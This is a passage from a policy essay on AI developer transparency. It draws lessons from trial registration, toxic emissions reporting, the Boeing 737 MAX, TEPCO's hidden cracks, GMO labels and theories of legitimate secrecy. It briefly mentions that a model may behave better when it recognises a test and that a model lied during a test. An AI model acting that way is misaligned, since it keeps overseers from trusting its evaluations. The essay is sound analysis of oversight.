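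European figures seem contradictory. *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (Clinical Leader, August 2026) described a study in which fewer than half of the trials due to report had fully complied on time. Three months later, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) noted that less than 10% of results were missing, according to the regulator's own figures.

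Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. The study treated a trial as non-compliant if its summary was late, lacked a version for lay readers, or omitted basic facts such as the number of participants. Some companies had uploaded documents with the data blacked out. Bruckner says regulators do not appear to check whether the documents contain everything the law requires, so a company could improve the official figure by uploading a nearly empty file. The regulator had also begun sending more reminders over the summer.

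There is much less evidence on trust. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* warns that unreported results may lead patients to distrust medical research, but it does not measure whether they do. In 2019, twelve years after Congress made registration compulsory, the pharmaceutical industry came last in Gallup's ratings of American industries. Drug prices and the opioid crisis are more likely reasons than unreported trials, which few patients know about. If registration increased trust in drug companies at all, other grievances outweighed the gain.

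### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans who lived near similar plants wanted to know what they were releasing, but no national record of toxic emissions existed. In 1986 Congress created one, the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report every year how much of it they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each plant.

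Most of these releases were legal. Many companies had never added up their own, so the new disclosure requirement made them collect the information as well as publish it. In 1988, a year before the EPA published its first figures, Monsanto's chief executive pledged to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted to those figures in June 1989. On average, shares in the companies that reported emissions did worse than the wider market would have predicted, so publication could cost a company money even if it had broken no law. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found a similar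 fall in share prices when a European register named polluting German firms. However, a study of American forest products companies found no clear reaction among investors.

Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, but companies estimated their own emissions and could lower the figures by changing how they calculated them. In 2006 Hamilton and the political scientist Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the large reductions firms reported did not always match changes in the readings.

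Even an accurate figure could mislead, because the Inventory counted chemicals by weight. If a plant stopped releasing 100 tonnes of a mild solvent and began releasing 1 tonne of a chemical 200 times as toxic, its reported releases would fall by 99 tonnes while their total toxicity doubled.

Some of the real reductions may also have had other causes. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied petroleum refineries and judged that people had overstated the Inventory's effect. She thought it most likely helped by giving state and local governments data they could act on, which makes it harder to credit investors with most of the change. The firms that lost the most value may also have been able to cut emissions most cheaply, so Konar and Cohen's finding does not prove that the stock market caused the cuts.

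Residents' reactions were less clear than investors'. Earlier researchers found that the data did not change households' behavior, but Sanders found that later additions to the Inventory led people to revise their beliefs about local pollution. These researchers did not measure whether residents trusted the factories' owners, which is different from knowing how much the factories emit.

### The conditions for success

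Disclosure changed conduct most when somebody with power over the company used the information. Journal editors could refuse to publish unregistered trials, which mattered to researchers who needed publications. The editors' policy had a large effect within months, whereas the FDA had yet to fine anyone nearly two decades after Congress passed its law. Compulsion mattered in all three industries, but a legal duty that nobody enforces can be weaker than a private rule with a real penalty.

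A standard format also helps outsiders compare many companies. Investors could rank factories because every plant reported the same chemicals in the same units. Registration similarly lets readers check each trial against its plan. The tobacco documents had no standard format, and an investor or a smoker would have needed a long time to compare them. They were effective because lawyers had the time and money to read millions of pages, and courts could impose penalties based on a few memos.

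Disclosure rules work well only if somebody checks the disclosures. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* identified ten antidepressant trials that had negative results but were published as positive. Outsiders could detect this only because the FDA held the original plans and results. No equivalent record existed for factory emissions, so researchers had to rely on whatever air monitors were nearby.

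### How well the comparison fits AI

Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco to argue that AI developers should be open, but say they are not suggesting that the companies share the tobacco industry's motives. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were harmful and denied it, whereas AI developers are often unsure what their models can do, and some, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published evidence against themselves. If a court released an AI lab's internal papers, readers might find researchers disagreeing about a risk rather than a settled finding that the lab had hidden.

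In one respect, secrecy matters more in AI than it did in tobacco. Doctors could count deaths among smokers without the tobacco companies' help, but nobody outside an AI lab can study a model that the lab has not released. Even for released models, developers hold the most complete evidence. Waiting for lawsuits to force disclosure would also be a poor plan, because the tobacco cases succeeded only after decades of deaths.

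The energy industry is a closer comparison for AI because it too faced uncertainty about future harm. Bommasani and colleagues describe how oil companies' researchers projected future warming quite accurately in the 1970s and 1980s, while the companies told the public that the science was speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. The companies could not have been certain about a harm decades away, but they could have published their forecasts. An AI developer that privately expects its next model to be dangerous is in the same position.

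Emissions are a worse match for AI risk, which has no unit like the tonne. Counting incidents instead could make careful developers look worse. Suppose one developer monitors its models closely and catches 40 of 50 incidents, while another catches 20 of 200. A public table would show the first with twice as many incidents as the second, although it actually had a quarter as many. Factories that measured their emissions carefully faced a milder version of this problem.

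Medicine offers the most useful comparison because companies can report results selectively without knowingly hiding the truth. An AI developer can run dozens of safety tests, publish only the reassuring results, and sincerely believe that the other tests were flawed. Registering the tests in advance would reveal which ones it left out. But AI has fewer agreed measures than medicine, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so even a complete record could be wrong. AI developers would also have to publish results sooner than drug companies do. US law gives drug companies a year after a trial's main measurements are complete to post the results, and a frontier AI developer may replace a model within that time.

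## How do industries the public cannot inspect keep its confidence?

Airliner designs are trade secrets, and few passengers could judge them even if Boeing and Airbus published them. Millions of people still fly every day. Nuclear power is about as hard for outsiders to assess, but people are much warier of it.

In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people, mostly young Americans, Germans and Dutch, to rate 33 risks on seven-point scales. Participants thought commercial aviation was less risky than nuclear power (3.27 against 4.57). Knowledge does not explain the difference, because they felt they knew slightly less about aviation (3.82 against 4.11). They also had more confidence in the authorities that regulate aviation (4.30 against 3.85).

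### Trust by way of an inspector

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, that the design meets published safety standards. Engineers submit drawings, calculations and test results, most of which the public never sees. The worse a failure would be, the stronger the evidence must be that it won't happen. No single fault may be able to cause a catastrophic failure, and the probability of such a failure must be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have such a failure about once a century on average (10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01 a year). Passengers can find out what the manufacturer had to prove, even though they can't see most of the evidence.

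When an airliner crashes in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it finds. Congress made the Board independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as well as airlines and manufacturers. The Board cannot order changes, but the FAA must reply to its recommendations. International rules define the purpose of an investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. Because investigators often criticise the industry in public, people have some reason to believe them when they clear it.

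Aviation also collects reports of near-accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system and asked the space agency NASA to run it, since pilots might not confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it publishes a report, so the public can learn about a hazard without learning which pilot reported it. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

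### The Boeing 737 MAX

These safeguards failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

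The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the use of the switches. The next day's crew, who did not have this information, counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. United's 1974 warning about a near miss had also failed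 to reach the people who most needed it.

Boeing had also withheld information. With the FAA's agreement, it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so many pilots did not learn about the system until after the first crash. MCAS originally worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and when the FAA agreed to the omission, it did not know that Boeing had extended the system to low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA group that set pilots' training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. Boeing had a financial motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

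Boeing had some warning of the danger. It assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to this kind of malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA.

The FAA could have demanded to see all of this, but it relied on Boeing to point out what mattered. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. But delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. The failure here was in how information passed from Boeing to the FAA and between offices within the FAA.

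The FAA also kept its risk estimate from the public. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. European regulators, which had largely relied on the FAA's certification, then insisted on reviewing the aircraft themselves.

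Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant model had crashed twice in less than five months.

Surveys found that the crashes had badly damaged confidence in the MAX. Boeing's research in December 2019 found that about 40% of regular flyers were unwilling to fly on it, the New York Times reported. Confidence in flying generally held up better. US airlines carried a record number of passengers in 2019, when the MAX was grounded for most of the year. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of another MAX in mid-air, about seven in ten Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that air travel was safe.

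People may have kept trusting the wider system because it had visibly grounded the aircraft. But many passengers never check which model they are flying on, and some have no practical alternative to flying. None of these surveys followed the same people from before the crashes, so they can't show how much each reason mattered.

### Why trust is hard to regain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had much more effect than good news. He suggested this was partly because bad news tends to be a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good management mostly consists of nothing going wrong.

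This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either should be only 50.2% confident that it is well run after a year without an accident. If there is an accident that year instead, their confidence should fall to 9%, and it would then take about 254 years without an accident to bring it back to 50%.

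The only good news that had a large effect on Slovic's students was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down. The board would have given people with no stake in the company the power to act on what they found, even though it would not have helped the students understand nuclear physics.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), a pair of surveys on the nuclear industry and the food supply, found that people's reactions to news depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. This may be why airlines recover from crashes more easily than the nuclear industry recovers from accidents.

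### Does trust stand in for knowledge?

If people rely on regulators because they don't understand a technology, trust should matter less to those who do understand it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this by asking 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge. Greater trust went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but trust was not significantly correlated with either for hazards they knew well.

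The finding became influential, but Pauer and colleagues could not reproduce it. They asked the same questions of more than ten times as many people and had registered their main analysis in advance. Among people who felt they knew little about a risk, those whose trust was one standard deviation higher perceived the risk as 0.15 standard deviations lower, on average. Among those who felt knowledgeable, the figure was 0.18. The difference is statistically significant and in the opposite direction to the original result, but it is too small to have much practical importance.

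This weakens the idea that people would stop depending on trust if they knew more, which the polls on AI also gave little reason to believe. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and people who feel well informed about nuclear power may still be unable to inspect a reactor. Siegrist (2021) cautions in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a later review of the field, that most of the research consists of surveys, which reveal little about cause. People may fear a technology because they distrust its regulators, but the fear could also come first and cause the distrust.

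Pauer and colleagues also looked at personal control, in an analysis they had not planned in detail. Trust was slightly more closely linked to perceived risk among people who felt they had too little control. Passengers and people who live near reactors both depend on someone else to manage the danger, however much they know about it.

### TEPCO's hidden cracks

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) damaged confidence in Japanese nuclear power by concealing faults that were mostly not dangerous in themselves. In August 2002 the government revealed that the company had falsified inspection records for years. In *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, TEPCO covers 29 suspected cases and admits improper conduct in 16. Most concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Several times, English-language inspection reports mentioned cracks that TEPCO left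 out of the Japanese versions.

TEPCO physically hid some evidence of cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. After finding a crack in a cooling pipe in 1993, it installed four clamps and painted them black so that nobody would notice them. In 1998, inspectors visited another reactor there after an anonymous tip about cracks. The company deleted the cracks from its report and placed a metal plate to hide them from the inspectors.

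TEPCO's regulator had a chance to expose the problem two years before it became public. In July 2000 an employee of General Electric, whose subsidiary inspected the reactors, wrote to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency under his own name. The next day the agency asked TEPCO to check for irregularities, and TEPCO replied within hours that it could not confirm any. That December, according to sources quoted by The Japan Times (2002), the agency sent TEPCO documents that included the informant's name and signature. NASA's reporting system exists partly to prevent informants from being exposed in this way.

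The agency's preliminary findings suggested that only 6 of the 29 cases might have broken technical requirements, and it found no problem with 14. As many as eight reactors might have been running with cracks, but the agency saw no immediate danger. Japan then had no clear standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a reactor already in use, which gave TEPCO a reason to hide even harmless faults. Japan introduced one after the scandal. Rules that treat every defect as a violation can encourage concealment, whereas aviation's reporting system makes it safer to admit a mistake.

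TEPCO's president, Nobuya Minami, resigned over the concealment and apologised for damaging public trust, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. By the spring of 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors had shut down, at least temporarily. The company later told the government about nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, Dawn reported. The public could not tell from the first confession how much was still hidden.

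In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant needed to cool its reactors. The cracks did not cause the disaster, but TEPCO had again withheld a warning. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, far above the height it was built to withstand. The company did not show this figure to the regulator until four days before the disaster. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, from the National Diet of Japan, blamed the accident on collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators, and judged that it was preventable.

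After the Fukushima accident, TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, although its own guidelines would have let it announce one within days. In 2016 its president called this a cover-up. Pew found that 70% of Japanese people wanted their country to rely less on nuclear power by 2012, up from 44% in the spring of 2011. The accident alone could have caused that shift, but the concealment gave people a reason to doubt the company and the regulator when they said that other reactors were safe.

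### Labels on genetically modified food

People can do little but trust the experts on aviation and nuclear power, whereas shoppers can often avoid a food if they know what is in it. In July 2016 Vermont became the only US state to put into effect a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Many scientific organisations opposed such laws, partly because labels might make people think the food was unsafe. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that opposition to the food fell in Vermont relative to the rest of the country.

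The 7,871 responses came from telephone surveys in Vermont and online surveys in the rest of the country. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more opposition in Vermont or more concern elsewhere.

| Survey | Labels required before survey | Vermont | Rest of US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | No | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | No | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
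| March 2016 | No | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 | Yes | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | Yes | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Across all respondents, the average gap shrank from 0.63 points before the labels to 0.34 afterwards, a relative fall of 0.28 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow different trends and estimates the fall at 0.59 points. They divided this by 3.08, the predicted level of opposition after labelling. Dividing it by 3.67, the level the model implies without labels, gives 16%.

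Even the smaller estimate depends heavily on two surveys, one just before the law took effect, when the gap was unusually wide, and one just after, when it was unusually narrow. By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as in March 2014 and wider than in March 2015. The labels may have had a brief effect, or opposition may have peaked as the law approached and then returned to normal. The experiment was also short. A federal law overrode Vermont's within a month, although labels stayed on many packages.

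Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed genetically modified food, while other Americans said how worried they were about it as a health hazard. This difference does not matter if the two answers would have changed in step without the labels, but they might not have. Thousands of people answered, but only one state had the labels, so other events in Vermont that year could have affected the result. The study is still useful evidence against the fear that labels would cause alarm, since opposition did not rise after they appeared.

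Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may have given people a sense of control, which earlier research had linked to lower perceived risk. A shopper who can avoid genetically modified food has less need to trust the companies that make it. In support of this explanation, the labels gave no information about safety, only that a product was made wholly or partly with genetic engineering. The share of Vermonters who had sought or noticed information about genetic engineering also did not change significantly, so they probably had not become better informed.

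However, the study did not measure control. Lusk told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers may instead have seen the labels on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be acceptable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could label products from an unfamiliar company and tell only some shoppers that an unmodified alternative was available. If control matters more than information, the label should reassure mainly the shoppers who know they have a choice.

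### Which of these does AI have?

AI has some independent inspectors, but they see much less than the FAA can. Government institutes and organisations such as METR test some frontier models, often on terms agreed with the developer. They have no accepted threshold to apply, like aviation's one in a billion. Models are also so hard to interpret that even full access would rarely let inspectors trace a failure to its cause, the way an aircraft engineer can trace a dive to a faulty sensor.

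There are few public findings against AI developers. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face resembled a crash inquiry, and some companies report their own models' misbehaviour, whereas TEPCO concealed faults at its reactors. But AI has no established equivalent of NASA's reporting system that would let staff at any company describe a near miss without risking their jobs. One developer's lessons from a near miss may therefore not reach its rivals, just as United's warning did not reach TWA.

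Consequences for AI companies are also harder to see. Regulators publicly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but governments have rarely forced a developer to withdraw a model. Millions of safe landings are good evidence about the risk of the next flight, whereas ordinary use of a chatbot reveals little about rare failures. And people cannot avoid AI's effects the way Vermont's shoppers could avoid a food.

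The public could come to trust an AI inspectorate before it deserved that trust. People trusted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX because of the agency's record, and they could not have known that Boeing had kept the agency from understanding the system that would cause two crashes. An inspector of AI companies would need to be able to search for problems that a company had not pointed out, and to hear from employees without revealing their names to the company.

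## When can an AI company's secrecy be justified?

Boeing keeps its designs secret from passengers, and few people object, because the FAA can demand to see them. Secrecy seems acceptable under some conditions, and philosophers have tried to say what those are, mostly for governments. They are asking about normative legitimacy, which public opinion does not settle, since a company that everyone trusts could still be keeping secrets it has no right to keep.

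### Power that nobody can examine

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Suppose a developer follows the rule "publish safety tests only when the results are good". If it announced this rule, people would take its silence as a sign of bad results, and the rule would no longer hide them, so it fails Kant's test. But a developer that withholds its model's weights to stop criminals from copying them can announce that policy without making it less effective.

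Kant's publicity test leaves room for secrecy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it applies to the maxim behind an action and not to the action itself. The test can show that a policy is unjust, but not that it is just. Kant saw that people with enough power do not need to hide their intentions. A developer with no serious rivals, for example, could openly announce that it will release dangerous models. A company can also persuade itself that its policy would survive publicity. The philosopher David Luban suggested that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity when they expect actual publicity.

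Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. One of his examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that informs decisions about whether American defendants stay in jail before trial. The chief executive of the company that owns COMPAS could influence these decisions across many jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. In the past, no individual could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

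Lazar argues that good results are not usually enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also follow known rules, answer to others when they break them, and have authorisation from the people they affect. He therefore argues that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether these conditions are met, which he calls the publicity requirement. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it is following the rules. They could not challenge its decisions or hold anyone responsible for them, so its power would not be legitimate however well it behaved.

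Consent has the same weakness when people lack information. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of use has not agreed to let it steer her towards certain products if she has no way of knowing that it does, and she cannot object to it either. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that informed consent matters because it shows that a transaction did not rest on deception or coercion.

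A company does not have to publish everything to explain how it uses its power. Lazar holds that whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience needs to do with it. People who want to judge a developer's use of power need to know what rules it gives its models, who approved a release and on what evidence, but they rarely need to know the architecture. A developer can explain why it released a model even if it cannot explain the model's answers.

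### Does a private company owe less than a state?

A company can reply that it is not a government. States tax and imprison people, who cannot easily leave, whereas a dissatisfied customer can buy from someone else. A bakery, for example, has to tell customers about allergens but may keep its recipes secret. Lazar himself exempts from the publicity requirement decisions that are rightly up to one person, such as some gifts and personal relationships. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary of the later version of his paper, applies the requirement to "governing power", which an AI company may deny having.

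Many people affected by AI are not customers, however. A job applicant does not choose the model that screens her application, and a bank's customers may lose money if criminals use AI to break into its systems. Neither can avoid the risk by cancelling a subscription. O'Neill observes that nobody can opt out of public harms. Even a paying customer may find it hard to switch if her business has spent years building on a model, and the new supplier may withhold the same information. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar thinks existing theories focus too narrowly on the state and is looking for principles that apply to anyone who holds power.

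AI companies may still owe the public less explanation than states do. A small developer with a few hundred users has little power over anyone, and even the largest developer cannot imprison people. What a company owes plausibly grows with its power and with how hard its decisions are to avoid. It would owe the public little explanation of how it designed its app, a good deal about which political questions its chatbot avoids, and even more about a release that could help strangers build weapons. The bakery fits this view too, since it must disclose allergens because customers can't see them and could be badly hurt.

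### What secrecy protects

Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy, but each one justifies withholding only certain things.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it cannot justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Weights; details of the company's security | What the model can do; how the company tests it |
| Help to attackers | Unrepaired flaws; ways around safeguards | The fact that a model is dangerous; flaws since repaired |
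| Rivals and hostile states | Architecture; training methods; raw reasoning text | Incidents; rules for deciding on a release |
| Trade secrets | The same technical details; how the company selects its training data | Known dangers to users or the public |
| Users' privacy | Conversations; personal information in training data | Totals and statistics that identify nobody |
| Frank discussion | Drafts and internal arguments | The final decision and the reasons for it |

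The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, which are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. A developer that wrongly withholds weights can correct the mistake by publishing them later, but it cannot undo publication. The size of the risk depends on the model, and companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have judged that publishing their weights was worth it.

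A developer can also protect people from attackers without hiding that a danger exists. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Secrecy about safeguards prevents outsiders from studying them and reporting their faults. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. AI safeguards do not yet meet that standard, and a developer may be unable to quickly repair a fault that an outsider publishes. Secrecy is easier to defend while the developer is repairing a fault than as a permanent substitute for repairing it.

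Keeping secrets from rivals can serve the public interest, because everyone might be less safe if a careful developer lost its lead to a careless one or to a hostile government. But companies also profit from keeping their lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive explains a company's secrecy. One test is how much a rival would gain from the information. A detailed training method could save it months of work, while a report that a model lied during a test would save it very little. Some cases are harder to judge, because a rival can learn where to look just from hearing that something is possible.

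Trade secrecy rewards companies for investing in discoveries that others could otherwise copy. Hiding a failed safety test can also be worth a lot of money, but only because customers would have behaved differently had they known, so the reason for protecting inventions does not justify it. Even a genuine trade secret may have to be disclosed when the stakes for other people are high. For example, a defendant who stays in jail partly because of a COMPAS score has a stronger interest in knowing how the program works than its owner's rivals do.

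Privacy differs from other reasons for secrecy because it protects the users, so the company has a duty to keep their information secret and no right to waive that duty. Privacy can also be a reason to withhold a model's weights, since models sometimes memorise personal details from their training data.

Employees may also be more candid if they do not expect the public to read what they write. A review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* for the Independent Institute describes a similar argument that public deliberation in parliaments has costs as well as benefits. O'Neill notes that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe might leave that out of a memo that journalists could later read. That risk justifies keeping the memo private, but not withholding the reasons for the company's final decision.

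### Secrets that people can debate

A company that gives one of these reasons may be telling the truth, but outsiders cannot verify it without seeing what the company has withheld. Government secrecy poses the same problem, and *Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), proposes a way to handle it. Citizens can hold officials to account only for actions they know about, yet some policies citizens want would fail if their details were public. Thompson argues that officials may keep a secret if the public can debate the decision to keep it.

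Police patrols in unmarked cars are a simple example. Publishing a list of the cars would defeat their purpose, but voters can know that the police use them, debate whether they should, and elect a government that bans them. The test requires a real debate about the policy, so it is stricter than Kant's, which requires only that the policy could survive one. It is still much easier to meet than a rule of full disclosure.

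An AI company with a good reason for secrecy can still fail Thompson's test if nobody knows it is keeping a secret. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff failed because they barred staff from revealing that the agreements existed. A company that never mentions its most capable internal models fails for the same reason. By contrast, when Google said it withheld details of its training data partly to stop people from poisoning the data, critics could ask whether a summary of the data would help an attacker.

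Critics of a company's secrecy can argue only in general terms, because they do not know what is being kept secret. Voters understand roughly what an unmarked police car does, but few people can picture what an AI company's training methods might reveal, so somebody they trust may need to examine the secret for them. People may also be able to debate a general policy but not its use in a particular case. Most would agree that a developer should withhold instructions for a biological weapon, but they cannot tell whether a given blacked-out page contains any.

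Thompson's test also assumes that the debate can change the secrecy policy. Voters can replace a government that keeps too many secrets, but a company can announce its policy, listen to the objections and carry on. A company would meet the purpose of the test only if someone outside it had the power to overrule its decision.

AI companies may have a weaker claim to secrecy than states. *DEMOCRATIC AUTHORITY AND STATE SECRECY*, which revisits Thompson's argument, notes that political authority is content-independent. A law binds citizens because of who made it, whether or not they agree with it. If so, a democratic government might claim some authority to make decisions whose details citizens don't know. An AI company has no comparable authority over the public, so it has to justify its secrets by its reasons for keeping them.

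### Information that nobody can check

O'Neill doubts that openness is the right aim. She wants well-placed trust, for which people need to trace particular claims to particular sources and check them in some way. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Patients, for example, used to trust doctors who kept their records confidential. More disclosure does little to prevent deception, and can produce so much unsorted material that false claims are harder to spot.

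By this standard, a developer that publishes a long system card may give people less than one that makes a few claims they can test. Some claims are much easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts two cryptographic attacks that the company's models found. One broke a weaker version of a signature scheme called HAWK within hours, so anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The other, which only sped up an existing kind of attack, is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help confirm such a result, but experts still have to make sure the theorem means what people think it means.

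Safety claims also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it refuses to give dangerous instructions, but hardly anyone outside the company can check a claim that its researchers looked for signs of deception and found none.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency. For instance, people may look inside a system without understanding it, or understand it but have no power to change it. A company can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones, and a description may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as the code. *Beyond transparency* warns that publishing details of the algorithms governments use can leave citizens dependent on experts. It argues for explanations that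 help the public scrutinise power and establish who is responsible.

These are good arguments against relying on disclosure alone, but they only weakly support secrecy. Checking a claim requires some information, and examining the people around a model means finding out who can stop a release and what they are paid to achieve. Not every reader has to do the checking. In O'Neill's own account of "intelligent accountability", institutions report to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* similarly argues that audits should affect trust only by revealing whether someone deserves it.

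Secrecy and deception are also harder to separate than O'Neill's contrast suggests, though she accepts that some secrecy supports deception. As with the missing antidepressant trials, a developer that published only its reassuring tests could mislead people without stating anything false. The apparent fall in trust as openness increased, which O'Neill also notes, is weak evidence against openness, partly because she doubts that people trust less than they used to.

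### Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptography statement

A recent case shows how much these tests can settle. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. According to the companies, these weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and pose no immediate danger to the public. The weaknesses do not affect new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which the companies urged everyone to adopt sooner.

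OpenAI and Anthropic first told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptographic algorithms, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had said whether the weaknesses break those algorithms completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them.

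Companies can easily justify withholding methods that people could use to attack systems much of the world relies on. They could announce this rule without defeating its purpose, and Anthropic had earlier acted consistently with it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* publicly described attacks on HAWK and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES, because the attacks did not affect any systems in use.

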